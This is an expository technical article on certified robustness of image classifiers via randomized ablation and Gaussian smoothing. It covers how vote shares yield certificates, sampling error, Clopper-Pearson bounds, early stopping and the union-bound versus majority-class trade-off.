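# Derandomized and randomized smoothing: estimation error, union bounds and the majority-class condition in certified robustness

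## How a vote over ablated inputs yields a robustness certificate

Randomized smoothing is a family of methods for proving that no attack below a stated size can change the label an image classifier gives to a particular image. These methods classify many degraded copies of the image and return the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, arithmetic on the vote shares proves that an attacker who controls only a small part of the image cannot change the result. The methods differ in how they degrade the image and in whether they classify every possible copy or only a random sample.

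The attacks in question rely on adversarial examples, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as inputs whose classification an attacker can switch to a class of the attacker's choosing, often by changing the input very slightly. In 2013 two research groups independently found an efficient way to construct them for neural networks, and newer models are still vulnerable. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, misled six commercial vision-language models using basic techniques known for over a decade.

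*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) divides defences into two groups. The first group, empirical defences, have held up against the attacks tried on them. A better attack may still defeat them, and NIST describes a long history of defences that looked sound against weak attackers and fell to stronger ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports a recent case. An undefended classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, correctly labelled 0.1% of test images when the attacker could change ten pixels. A second model, trained to withstand pixel attacks, correctly labelled 61.3% at twenty pixels under the standard suite of attacks. A new attack reduced that figure to 58.0% on the same model.

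A certified defence comes with a proof, for each image separately, that the label stays the same under every attack of a given kind and size, known or unknown. A certificate therefore gives a lower bound on an image's robustness, while a successful attack gives an upper bound. Certified accuracy, the usual summary figure, is the fraction of test images that the defence both classifies correctly and certifies against the stated attack size.

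The certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe an extreme case in which a classifier returns the same class with the same vote for every input. Its predictions are certified for every input, but it is useless. They also point out that an image may have been attacked before it reaches the classifier, in which case the certificate can apply to the wrong label. This is not a problem on a test set, where the experimenter knows the true labels and starts from clean images, but a deployed system doesn't know the true labels and can't assume its images are clean.

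### What the attacker may change

A proof needs an exact statement of the attacker's powers, which the field calls a threat model. Two of them matter here.

In a sparse attack, also called an L0 attack, the attacker picks any ρ features of the input and gives them any values. For an image, the features are pixels, so the attacker may turn a black pixel white, and the L0 distance between two images is the number of pixels at which they differ. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, count a colour pixel once, whether the attacker alters one of its three colour channels or all of them. Some other authors count channels separately, so attack sizes are not always comparable between papers.

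In a patch attack, the attacker may alter only the pixels within a single square, m pixels on a side, but may place it anywhere and fill it with anything. Researchers study this attack because it can be carried out physically. Someone who wants to fool a self-driving car's camera cannot edit scattered pixels in its memory but can put a sticker on a stop sign. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still uses essentially this model, in which the attacker may rewrite one of a set of permitted square regions and nothing outside it. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) cites an earlier attack in which a patch covering about 2% of the image reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

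Every m by m patch attack is also a sparse attack with ρ = m², so a certificate against any 25 altered pixels covers every 5 by 5 patch. The converse does not hold, because 25 scattered pixels do not fit inside a 5 by 5 square. A defence designed for patches can exploit the fact that the altered pixels must lie close together.

### The base classifier and the vote

Levine and Feizi built randomized ablation as a defence against sparse attacks. Ablating an image means replacing all but a chosen part of it with a null value that stands for "no information here". Randomized ablation keeps k pixels, chosen uniformly at random, and nulls the rest. In Levine and Feizi's example, an image has five pixels with values 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, and keeping the second, fourth and fifth gives null, 1, null, 0, 1.

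An ordinary neural network, the base classifier, then labels each copy. Because each copy retains so few pixels, Levine and Feizi trained the network on ablated images with the same k that they used at test time. They also encoded null so that it would not look like a colour. A grey pixel of brightness s enters the network as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a null pixel as (0, 0), which no real brightness can produce. This encoding helped little by itself; filling the missing pixels with the average grey of the training set instead lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by half a percentage point. The network does, however, need to be able to distinguish retained pixels from missing ones. A concurrent scheme by Lee and colleagues filled the gaps with random values, which hides that information, and on the same digits its typical certificate covered 4 pixels, compared with 8 for randomized ablation.

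For an image x, let p_c(x) be the vote share of class c, the exact fraction of all possible ablated copies of x that the base classifier assigns to c. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the largest vote share, and the class with the second-largest share is the runner-up. Although people speak of random ablation, the vote shares are defined over all the copies, so the image and base classifier fully determine the smoothed classifier's answer, even when nobody can compute it.

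### How far an attack can move a vote share

Everything rests on one theorem. If x′ differs from x in at most ρ of its d features, then the vote share of every class changes by at most

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The quantity Δ is the overlap probability, the largest fraction of copies that can contain any attacked feature.

For any choice of k features to retain, ablating the rest produces one copy of the clean image x and one of the attacked image x′. If the attack altered none of the k retained features, the two copies are identical, because ablation has removed every altered feature. The base classifier then gives both copies the same label, so this choice of features contributes the same vote before and after the attack.

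Now suppose that a copy retains at least one altered feature. The base classifier's vote on that copy may change in any way, so the proof must allow for the worst case, in which all such copies voted for class c before the attack and none do afterwards, or the reverse. Therefore p_c can change by at most the fraction of copies that retain an altered feature.

Δ is the fraction of ablated copies that retain at least one altered feature. There are C(d, k) ways to choose the k retained features. If the attacker altered exactly ρ features, C(d − ρ, k) of these choices avoid them all, so Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k)/C(d, k). An attacker who alters fewer than ρ features affects fewer copies, so the bound still holds.

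We can check this by hand for the five-pixel image with k = 3, which has ten possible copies. An attack on the first pixel leaves the four copies without that pixel unchanged. It can change the other six, so Δ = 0.6.

The argument holds for any base classifier that is a deterministic function from ablated images to labels, even if the attacker knows every weight in it. Choosing the ρ pixels cleverly doesn't help the attacker either, because every set of ρ pixels appears in the same number of copies. Ablation therefore doesn't rely on keeping random choices secret, as some defences do.

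### From vote shares to a certificate

Suppose class c wins the vote on the clean image. An attack can lower its share by at most Δ and can raise the share of a rival c′ by at most Δ. After the attack, then, c has at least p_c − Δ and c′ has at most p_c′ + Δ. The winner stays the winner if the first number exceeds the second for every rival, that is, if

p_c − p_c′ > 2Δ for every other class c′.

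We call this the plurality condition. It includes a factor of 2 because switching one copy's vote from one class to another changes the gap between them by two votes. The runner-up has the largest share among the rivals, so if the condition holds for the runner-up, it holds for all of them.

*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for the single top label, essentially no argument based only on the base classifier's vote shares can certify a lead of 2Δ or less. In the worst case, every copy touched by the attack votes for the leader beforehand and for the runner-up afterwards. The leader then loses the full Δ and the runner-up gains the full Δ, so a lead of 2Δ or less ends in a tie or a defeat. Real networks presumably do not behave this way, but the vote shares alone cannot rule it out.

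### Eight pixels on MNIST

MNIST, the set of handwritten digits already mentioned, consists of grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784. Levine and Feizi got their best results there by retaining k = 45 pixels, under 6% of the image. Let the attacker alter ρ = 8. A copy escapes if all 45 retained pixels avoid those 8, and the fraction of copies that do so is

(739/784) × (738/783) × … × (732/777) ≈ 0.622.

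Hence Δ ≈ 0.378, and the winning digit needs a lead of more than 2Δ ≈ 0.756. If 85% of the copies vote for the winning digit and 5% for the runner-up, the lead is 0.80 and the image is certified. If 85% vote for the winning digit and the remaining 15% all vote for the runner-up, the lead is 0.70 and the certificate fails. Certification can therefore depend on how the losing votes are spread, even when the winner's share is the same.

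The lead cannot exceed 1, which limits how many altered pixels any vote can certify against. Once Δ reaches one half, even a unanimous vote cannot certify robustness. At k = 45, this happens at 12 altered pixels. Retaining fewer pixels raises the limit, since each ablated copy is less likely to contain an attacked pixel, but it also gives the base classifier less information. The table lists the limit, calculated from the formula for Δ, alongside the accuracy and median certificate that Levine and Feizi measured.

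| Retained pixels k | Accuracy on clean images | Median certificate (pixels) | Ceiling for a unanimous vote (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.32% | none | 101 |
| 25 | 93.05% | 5 | 21 |
| 45 | 96.72% | 8 | 11 |
| 100 | 98.75% | 4 | 5 |

A median certificate of 8 means that certified accuracy at 8 pixels is at least one half, counting misclassified images as failures. With five pixels retained, the ceiling is very high but useless, because the base classifier is mostly guessing. With a hundred retained, most images come close to the ceiling, but it is low. The measured medians come from sampled votes and a somewhat stricter condition than the one above, so exact vote shares would give medians at least as high.

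The defense lowers accuracy. An undefended network classifies about 99% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 96.72% for the defended one. The loss is larger on harder images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.02% to 78.25% at k = 75, with a median certificate of 7 pixels. On ImageNet, it fell from 76.15% to 61.00% at k = 1,000, with a median certificate of 16 pixels.

Levine and Feizi also attacked their own MNIST classifier. The attack needed a median of 31 altered pixels to succeed, compared with 9 against an undefended network. The true median robustness lies between the proved 8 and the observed 31. The gap probably arises partly because the attack may not find the smallest change that works, and partly because the proof assumes that every copy the attacker alters switches its vote to the runner-up.

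Gaussian smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues analysed, follows the same pattern, but each copy is the whole image plus random noise of standard deviation σ, and the attacker may move the image a limited Euclidean distance. If the leading class has vote share p_A and the runner-up has p_B, the label cannot change within a distance of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

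The certificate described so far assumes that the vote shares are known. Computing them exactly for one MNIST digit at k = 45 would require running the base classifier on C(784, 45) ablated copies, which Levine and Feizi put at about 4 × 10⁷³. For a deep network, there is no formula that avoids this counting. The alternatives are to estimate the shares from a random sample and use confidence bounds, or to ablate the image in a way that leaves few enough copies to classify them all.

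## What estimating vote shares from samples costs

Levine and Feizi estimated the vote shares by classifying a random sample of the possible copies. To allow for sampling error, they used a deliberately low figure for the winner's vote share, which makes some certificates smaller than the exact shares would justify. An unlucky sample can still make this figure too high, so each image also has a small chance of receiving a false certificate.

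### The CERTIFY procedure

Levine and Feizi took their sampling method unchanged from Cohen and colleagues, who call it CERTIFY. The procedure first runs the base classifier on a small sample of copies and takes the most common label as its candidate class. It then discards those votes and draws a second, larger sample. It uses the candidate's count in the second sample to compute a lower confidence bound, which is at or below the candidate's true vote share with probability at least 1 − α. If the bound is high enough, CERTIFY returns the class and the size of attack the prediction can withstand. Otherwise it abstains.

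Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies for the first sample, 100,000 for the second, and a failure probability α of 0.001. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 copies for the first sample, 10,000 for the second, and an α of 0.05.

For ablation, "high enough" means above 1/2 + Δ. A class that keeps more than half the votes after the attack wins no matter how the other classes split the rest, so this majority-class condition requires a bound on only that class's vote share.

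A wrong guess in the first step usually leads only to an abstention. If the candidate's true share is below one half, the chance that its count in the second sample is high enough for a certificate is at most α.

The certificate applies to the answer that a count of all the copies would give. A deployed system also has to estimate that answer, and Cohen and colleagues wrote a second procedure, PREDICT, to do this. It returns the leading class only if its lead in the sample is too large to attribute to chance. Otherwise it abstains. In one of their ImageNet experiments, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions more common by pushing the vote close to a tie, even with an attack slightly smaller than the certified size. When Levine and Feizi attacked their own classifier, they counted an abstention as a successful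 attack.

### Why the candidate needs a separate sample

A confidence bound on a class's vote share is valid if the class is chosen before the votes are sampled. Choosing the class with the most votes in a sample, and then bounding its share from the same sample, favours classes whose sampled share is above their true share by chance.

Suppose a base classifier's labels split evenly over ten classes, each with a true vote share of 10%. In a sample of 100 copies, the leading class typically gets about 15 votes by chance. At α = 0.05, a lower confidence bound on a class's vote share wrongly exceeds 10% in about 4% of samples if the class is chosen before sampling, but in about a third of samples if the class is whichever one leads.

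The error rate rises less in CERTIFY itself, because a certificate requires more than half the votes and at most two classes can have shares near one half. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, give a simplified version of the procedure that uses one sample for both steps. Its worst case is an almost even split between two classes. Either class could then win a majority by chance, and the chance of a false certificate is close to 2α instead of α. For ablation at 8 pixels on MNIST, the threshold is 0.878, and the problem practically disappears because two classes cannot both have shares near that value.

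The separate sample adds only a tenth to the number of samples Levine and Feizi use and a thousandth to the number Cohen and colleagues use, and with it the stated α needs no correction. Researchers have kept the practice. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to perceptual hashes (fingerprints for recognising known images), draws two independent samples. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), whose certificates cover a controller's sequence of actions, requires users to fix the event they want to bound before they sample.

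### The Clopper-Pearson bound

CERTIFY's lower bound dates from a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. If the candidate class wins x of n sampled copies, the binomial distribution gives the chance of seeing x or more votes for any supposed true share p. When that chance is α or less, p is too small to explain the count credibly. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound is the point at which the chance first rises above α, so every smaller share is ruled out. Software usually computes the bound as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1 (or as zero if x is zero), which is the form *Double Down on Defense* gives.

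Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, gives the estimation error, up to a constant factor, as

√(p(1 − p) log(1/α) / n).

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many copies. Reducing the failure probability α takes far fewer extra copies, because the number needed depends on α only through its logarithm. Going from α = 0.05 to α = 0.001 makes false certificates fifty times rarer and takes about 3.5 times as many copies for the same error. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that their certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α.

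The factor p(1 − p) makes the error smaller for lopsided votes. When the vote is nearly unanimous, the error is instead proportional to log(1/α)/n.

### The ceiling on a unanimous sample

Even if all n copies vote for the same class, the true share might be slightly below 1. A class with share p gets all n votes with probability pⁿ, and setting this equal to α gives α^(1/n), the highest lower bound that a sample of n copies can produce.

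How much this matters depends on the certificate. When only one bound is used, Cohen and colleagues' Gaussian certificate guarantees a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. A base classifier that gave every noisy copy the same label would be robust at any distance, but a sample could certify only a finite one. The ablation certificate depends on p − 1/2, which cannot exceed one half, so raising p by the last fraction of a percent adds very little. The table gives both certificates for a unanimous sample at α = 0.001, calculated from the formulas.

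| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on the share | Gaussian certificate | Ablation certificate (MNIST, k = 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 9 pixels |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 11 pixels |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 11 pixels |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 11 pixels |
| Exact count | 1 | no limit | 11 pixels |

A thousand copies are enough for the ablation certificate to reach its absolute limit of 11 pixels. For the Gaussian certificate, each tenfold increase in copies adds less to the certified radius than the one before. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 10⁵ copies, while the formula gives about 220,000. In their plots, certified accuracy falls gradually as the attack grows, then drops sharply to zero at the distance where even a unanimous sample is no longer enough to certify a prediction.

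### How large the error is for ablation

Most images don't have unanimous votes, so ordinary estimation error matters more. On MNIST with k = 45, certifying 8 altered pixels requires a vote share above 0.878, and certifying 9 requires a share above 0.914, because the ninth pixel adds about 0.036 to Δ. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.05, the lower bound is typically about 0.005 below the true share.

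Sampling therefore reduces an image's certified robustness by a pixel only if its true vote share exceeds one of these thresholds by no more than about 0.005. If the shares are spread evenly over the 0.036 between thresholds, about one image in seven loses a pixel, and almost none loses two.

The same calculation works for the other datasets. The errors below are for an image whose share is just enough for the median certificate.

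| Dataset | Median certificate | Rise in Δ for one more pixel | Error with 10,000 copies, α = 0.05 | Error with 100,000 copies, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, k = 45 | 8 pixels | 0.036 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 75 | 7 pixels | 0.043 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| ImageNet, k = 1,000 | 16 pixels | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

Sampling shrinks certificates most on ImageNet, where altering one more of the 50,176 pixels barely raises Δ. The estimation error there is about half of that increase, so an average certificate loses about half a pixel, which is still small out of 16.

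To compare their results fairly with those of Lee and colleagues, Levine and Feizi repeated their MNIST and ImageNet certifications with 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, and the median certificates did not change. This fits the calculation, but the test was mild because the stricter α undid much of the benefit of the extra copies and the error fell by only about 40%. The median is also measured in whole pixels, so it can stay the same while a fair number of individual certificates improve.

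All these errors are for a bound on one class. Bounding every class would mean dividing α among them, which makes each bound looser.

### What the copies cost in computing time

With 100,000 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds on one graphics card to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. They certified only 500 ImageNet images. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that the full validation set of 50,000 would take over 1,500 hours at that speed. Levine and Feizi had the same difficulty with their attack on MNIST. Each query to the smoothed classifier took 10,000 evaluations of the base classifier, and they ran the attack on only 275 images.

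The simplest way to reduce computation is to draw fewer copies and accept smaller certificates. Seferis and colleagues measured how much the certificates shrink under Gaussian smoothing, using Cohen and colleagues' published models. Going from 10,000 copies to 1,000 reduced the average certified radius by 13% to 19% on CIFAR-10, depending on the noise level, and by 18% to 30% on ImageNet. With 100 copies, the CIFAR-10 average fell by about half.

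They also derived a rule of thumb that, if most images have vote shares above 0.8, the average radius from n copies is about 1 − 1.64z/√n times the average from exact shares, where z is the normal quantile for the chosen α. At α = 0.001, z is about 3.09, so the ratio is about 95% for 10,000 copies and 84% for 1,000. Ablation can probably tolerate small samples at least as well. On MNIST at α = 0.05, 1,000 copies give an error of about 0.017, which is less than half the Δ for one pixel.

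### Stopping early

A fixed sample size wastes computation on easy images. In Voráček's example, the true share is 0.5 and the question is whether it exceeds 0.4. With 1,000 copies, the chance of a wrong answer is already about two in a billion, so the other 99,000 copies of a standard run add almost nothing. But checking the votes as they arrive and stopping when the bound looks good can push the failure probability well above α, because each check adds another chance of error.

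*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure that tests an image against a preset attack size up to four times, allowing for the added chance of error from each test. After picking a candidate class, the procedure draws 100 fresh copies and computes a lower and an upper bound on the candidate's share. If the lower bound is high enough, it certifies the image. If the upper bound is too low, it stops without certifying it. Otherwise it repeats the test with fresh samples of 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 copies, as needed.

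Each of the four stages may fail with probability α/4. By the union bound, the chance that at least one stage fails is at most the sum of their individual chances, so the whole procedure fails with probability at most α. The last stage uses 120,000 copies instead of 100,000 to compensate for the stricter failure limit of α/4, so the procedure can still certify essentially the same maximum distance as CERTIFY.

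On CIFAR-10, with the noise level and the target radius both at 0.25, the first 100 copies settled 75% of the images, and only 3% reached the last stage. The procedure used a twentieth of the usual number of copies, and by the paper's stage figures, about three quarters of those went to the last 3% of images. At a radius of 0.75, the procedure used about a sixth of the usual number, because certification needs a higher vote share and more images go on to the later stages. Horváth and colleagues report their largest reduction, 55-fold, for an ensemble of ten networks at a small radius.

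The method also works for ablation, because only the threshold changes. If 99 of the first 100 copies of an MNIST digit vote for the same class, the lower bound at α/4 = 0.0125 is about 0.94, which is enough to certify 8 pixels without drawing more copies.

Voráček criticises the scheme for splitting α evenly between the stages, which weakens the small early samples, and for always giving up on images that are undecided after the last stage. He replaces the stages with a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each copy and ensures that all the intervals are correct together with probability at least 1 − α. The experimenter can then stop at any point or continue for as long as necessary. These intervals are somewhat wider than an interval for a sample size fixed in advance.

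The better-performing of Voráček's two constructions is based on an imaginary betting game. For each possible share p, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether each new copy will vote for the candidate, at odds that are fair if p is the true share. The gambler cannot go into debt, so by Ville's inequality, if p is the true share, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Voráček rules p out if the wealth reaches 1/α. The same bets work for every p, so one run of votes is enough to test them all, and a simple search finds the range of shares that are not ruled out.

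To decide whether a CIFAR-10 image was certifiable at radius 0.5, the betting method needed 531 copies on average, compared with 1,976 for staged sampling. At radius 2, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623. The size of the advantage depends on the model. When Voráček retrained the network and repeated the radius 0.5 experiment, the averages were 2,206 and 4,150.

All of these reductions in sample size apply to testing whether an image can be certified against one given attack size. Finding the largest attack size that can be certified for an image still requires a tight bound on the vote share, and therefore a large sample.

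Voráček also improves the fixed-sample bound itself. A count can take only n + 1 values, so the Clopper-Pearson bound is usually more cautious than α requires. Its failure probability is zero for any true share above α^(1/n). His version uses a random number w between 0 and 1 to interpolate between the bounds for neighbouring counts, which makes the failure probability exactly α. After a unanimous vote, for example, the bound is (α/w)^(1/n), or 1 if w is below α. No valid interval for a binomial share is tighter in his sense. The gain is greatest for shares close to 1, so it helps Gaussian certificates much more than ablation. One drawback is that identical vote counts can give certificates of different sizes, because the bound depends partly on a random number unrelated to the image.

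### Predicting the result of the vote

Several methods from 2026 try to avoid most of the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling in the space of images with calculations in the much smaller space of class probabilities, and reports a nearly tenfold reduction in computation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image in a single pass. They sample the votes once for a set of training images and use the counts as targets. Because the network's predictions can be too high, they compare its predictions on separate calibration images with Clopper-Pearson bounds, find a correction large enough for nearly all of those images, and subtract it from every later prediction. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the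 accuracy from ordinary sampling with up to 10,000 copies per image. After about 100,000 images, the method has saved as much computation as its training used.

However, the guarantee is weaker than CERTIFY's because it assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, and attacked images do not.

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) calibrate a quick test so that its error rate holds under attack, provided that the clean image behind each attacked one comes from the calibration distribution. On ImageNet, at a small radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images using 1,950 copies of each, while the quick test approved 56% using one. Both needed another 50 copies to find the label, so the total fell from 2,000 to 51. Running the full procedure on every image that the quick test rejected brought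 the share certified to 72%, but reduced the number of copies used for certification by only a factor of 2.5.

Their guarantee holds on average over inputs. At the 5% setting used in this experiment, on average at most 5% of inputs both pass the test and have a label that the attack changed. These errors could fall mainly on one class or one kind of image. By contrast, CERTIFY's α applies to each image separately, because the only randomness is in the draw of the copies.

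## The union bound over classes and the majority-class condition that avoids it

CERTIFY bounds only the candidate class's vote share. The plurality condition, p_c − p_c′ > 2Δ, compares the winner with every rival, so testing it on sampled votes requires a lower bound on the winner's share and an upper bound on every other class's share. The certificate is valid only if all of these bounds are correct, and with 1,000 classes, any of 1,000 bounds could be wrong.

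### A bound for every class

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, bounded every class in the first certified defence that worked on ImageNet. They started from differential privacy, a way of adding randomness to a computation on a database so that the output reveals little about any one record. In their version the image is the database and its pixels are the records. A randomized classifier is (ε, δ)-differentially private if an attack of the permitted size can raise the probability of any outcome from p to at most e^ε p + δ. For such a classifier, they proved that the top class stays on top if its expected score exceeds

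e^(2ε) × (expected score of the runner-up) + (1 + e^ε)δ.

Randomized ablation fits this scheme with ε = 0 and δ = Δ, because an attack changes any vote share by at most Δ. The threshold then becomes the runner-up's share plus 2Δ, which is the plurality condition. Levine and Feizi state the sampled version as a corollary of their theorem about Δ. With probability at least 1 − α, the label is safe if

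(lower bound on p_c) − Δ > (upper bound on p_c′) + Δ for every rival c′.

To make all the bounds hold at once, Lecuyer and colleagues used a union bound, allowing each of the C classes a failure probability of α/C. The probability that any bound fails is then at most α, even though the failures are dependent because each vote goes to only one class. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, and Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, divide α in the same way, which they call the Bonferroni correction, and use Clopper-Pearson intervals for the individual classes.

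Lecuyer and colleagues average the network's scores, which can be any numbers between 0 and 1, instead of counting votes. One of the tools they use for this is Hoeffding's inequality, which covers votes as a special case. For n copies and a failure probability of α/C, the one-sided estimation error is

√(ln(C/α) / 2n).

The number of classes appears only inside a logarithm. The table gives the error at n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, and the number of copies needed to reduce it to the one-class error.

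| Classes bounded | Failure probability for each | Error with 10,000 copies | Copies needed for the one-class error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.021 | 13,300 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.024 | 16,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.026 | 20,000 |

Bounding all 1,000 ImageNet classes therefore increases the error by about 40%, and doubling the sample cancels the increase. Each further tenfold rise in the number of classes requires about 3,300 more copies.

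Lecuyer and colleagues use 2C in place of C in their formula because they bound every class from both sides. This raises the error slightly, to 0.022 for ten classes and 0.027 for 1,000, but it lets the experimenter pick the top class from the same sample, since the bounds are valid whichever class leads. With only one bound per class, the experimenter needs a separate sample to choose which class gets the lower bound, as in CERTIFY.

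The estimation error is subtracted from the lead twice, once for the winner and once for the rival. The condition compares the lead with 2Δ, so the largest Δ that a sample can certify falls by exactly one error width. At the median certificates, bounding all ten MNIST classes instead of one adds 0.003 to the error and reduces the certified size by less than a tenth of a pixel. Bounding all 1,000 ImageNet classes adds 0.008 and reduces it by about half a pixel, because each additional pixel raises Δ by much less on ImageNet.

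Hoeffding's inequality also overestimates the error when votes are lopsided. If a class gets no votes in 10,000 copies, its Clopper-Pearson upper bound is 0.14%, even with α divided among 1,000 classes. The hundreds of ImageNet classes that get no votes for a given image are very unlikely to affect the certificate, but the union bound still assigns each of them a share of α.

Levine and Feizi cautioned that the simultaneous bounds used for the plurality condition can increase estimation error when there are many classes, even though the condition might seem to give the tighter certificate. They used the alternative from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in their experiments.

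### One bound that covers every rival

Suppose that each copy votes for at most one class. The vote shares then add up to at most 1, so no rival can have more than the winner leaves over:

p_c′ ≤ 1 − p_c for every rival c′.

Putting this largest possible rival into the plurality condition gives p_c − (1 − p_c) > 2Δ, which simplifies to

p_c > 1/2 + Δ.

This is the majority-class condition. If the lower bound on p_c is correct, then 1 minus that bound is a correct upper bound on every rival class's probability. No rival bound can fail separately, so the lower bound on p_c can use the full α, however many classes there are.

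In another corollary, Levine and Feizi prove the same condition, using the fact that a class that still has more than half the votes after the attack must win.

The same substitution works for Gaussian smoothing. In the full certificate, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), Cohen and colleagues replace the runner-up's share p_B with 1 − p_A. Since the normal distribution is symmetric, Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the certified distance becomes

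σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Here too, the condition is that the winning class keeps a majority. Moving the image by a distance r lowers that class's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) at worst, which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With two classes, the majority-class condition does not weaken the certificate, because the only rival receives every vote that the winner doesn't. With more classes, it still gives the best possible Gaussian certificate from p_A alone. Cohen and colleagues proved that at any larger distance, the smoothed label changes for some base classifier consistent with the known shares. The procedure's weakness is that CERTIFY has the vote counts for all the classes in its second sample but uses only one of them.

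### What the majority-class condition gives up

An image has four classes with vote shares of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and an attack can change each share by at most Δ = 0.25. The winner leads by 0.60, which is more than 2Δ = 0.50, so the plurality condition certifies the image. Even the worst attack leaves the winner with 0.45 and the strongest rival with 0.35. The majority-class condition requires a share above 0.75, so it rejects the image. That threshold covers the case where a single rival holds the remaining 0.30 and an attack raises it to 0.55, but here three classes split the remaining votes.

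The table compares the two conditions for several vote splits, assuming exact shares. The pixel counts are for MNIST with 45 retained pixels.

| Vote shares | Lead | Plurality condition | Majority-class condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40 | 3 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 | 4 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60 | 6 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 0.46, and 0.06 for each of nine others | 0.40 | 3 pixels | no certificate |

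In the last row, the winner has more than seven times as many votes as any rival, but the majority-class condition cannot certify it against any attack. The condition requires p_c to exceed 1/2 + Δ, and Δ is positive for any real attack, so no image whose winner has half the votes or less can be certified this way. CERTIFY abstains on all of these images, however many copies it draws.

In general, the loss depends on r, the combined share of votes that go to neither the winner nor the runner-up. With exact shares, the plurality condition certifies any Δ below (p_c − p_c′)/2, and the majority-class condition certifies any Δ below p_c − 1/2, which is lower by r/2.

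On sampled votes, the plurality condition gains r/2 over the majority-class condition but loses the extra error from the union bound over all classes. By the Hoeffding figures for 10,000 copies at α = 0.001, the gain exceeds the loss when r is more than about 0.6% with ten classes, or about 1.5% with 1,000 classes. In the 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 example, r is 20%. If a sample of 10,000 copies showed those shares, bounds on all ten MNIST classes would certify 5 pixels and the single bound would certify 3.

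The union bound adds so little estimation error that the majority-class condition gives a stronger certificate only when the top two classes receive almost all of the votes. Cohen and colleagues argue that votes are usually distributed roughly this way.

### Does the remainder go to one runner-up?

They defend the substitution p_B = 1 − p_A by reporting that, in their own classifiers, the votes the winner doesn't get go entirely to one runner-up much more often than they spread evenly over all the other classes. They conclude that 1 − p_A is a reasonably tight bound on the runner-up's share.

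Some of their ImageNet results support this. At σ = 0.25, PREDICT, which requires only a clear lead, returned the right label for 69% of images with 10,000 copies. CERTIFY, which requires a majority, returned the right label for 67% when any certified distance counted, however small. So only about 2% of images had a correct winner without a provable majority.

But their defence compares only two extremes. Votes can be spread very unevenly and still leave enough outside the top two classes to matter. Voráček certified each CIFAR-10 image both ways, with noise of σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The average certified distance was 0.50 with the majority-class bound and 0.61 with a separate bound on the runner-up, an increase of 22%.

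The two averages would be practically equal if the remainder always went to one class, but a little scattering is enough to produce a gap of this size. Suppose the winner has 60% of the votes, the runner-up has 32%, and the other eight classes share 8%. The runner-up then has four fifths of the remainder, much as Cohen and colleagues describe. The majority-class bound gives a distance of 0.25, and the full formula gives 0.36. The bound can therefore lose a good part of the certificate even if their observation is correct as stated.

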